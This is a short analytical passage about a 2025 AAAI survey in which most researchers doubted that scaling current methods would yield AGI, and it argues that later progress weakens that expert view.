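In a survey the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published in March 2025, 76% of 475 respondents, mostly academics, thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. They may still expect larger models to keep improving but think AGI also needs a new idea, such as a way for models to learn continuously from experience.

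Events since then haven't refuted that opinion, because no company has shown a system that matches people across the full range of mental work. But those events do weaken it as expert testimony. The median AI researcher surveyed a few months earlier did not expect AI to solve a problem like Navier–Stokes until about 2054. In July 2025, when the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt predicted rapid progress in mathematics, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of scaling, called the forecast "pure fantasy". People who misjudged what current methods could do within two years may also have misjudged the limits of those methods.

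The sceptics could reply that developers have done more than scale up the methods of early 2025. Kaplan attributes most of Anthropic's recent gains to better algorithms, and companies now use far more RL. If "scaling current approaches" includes improving large language models, next-token pretraining and RL for reasoning, all of which were in use when the survey came out, the sceptics' case has weakened. They may well be right if it means only increasing pretraining data and compute, but few companies are now trying to reach AGI that way.
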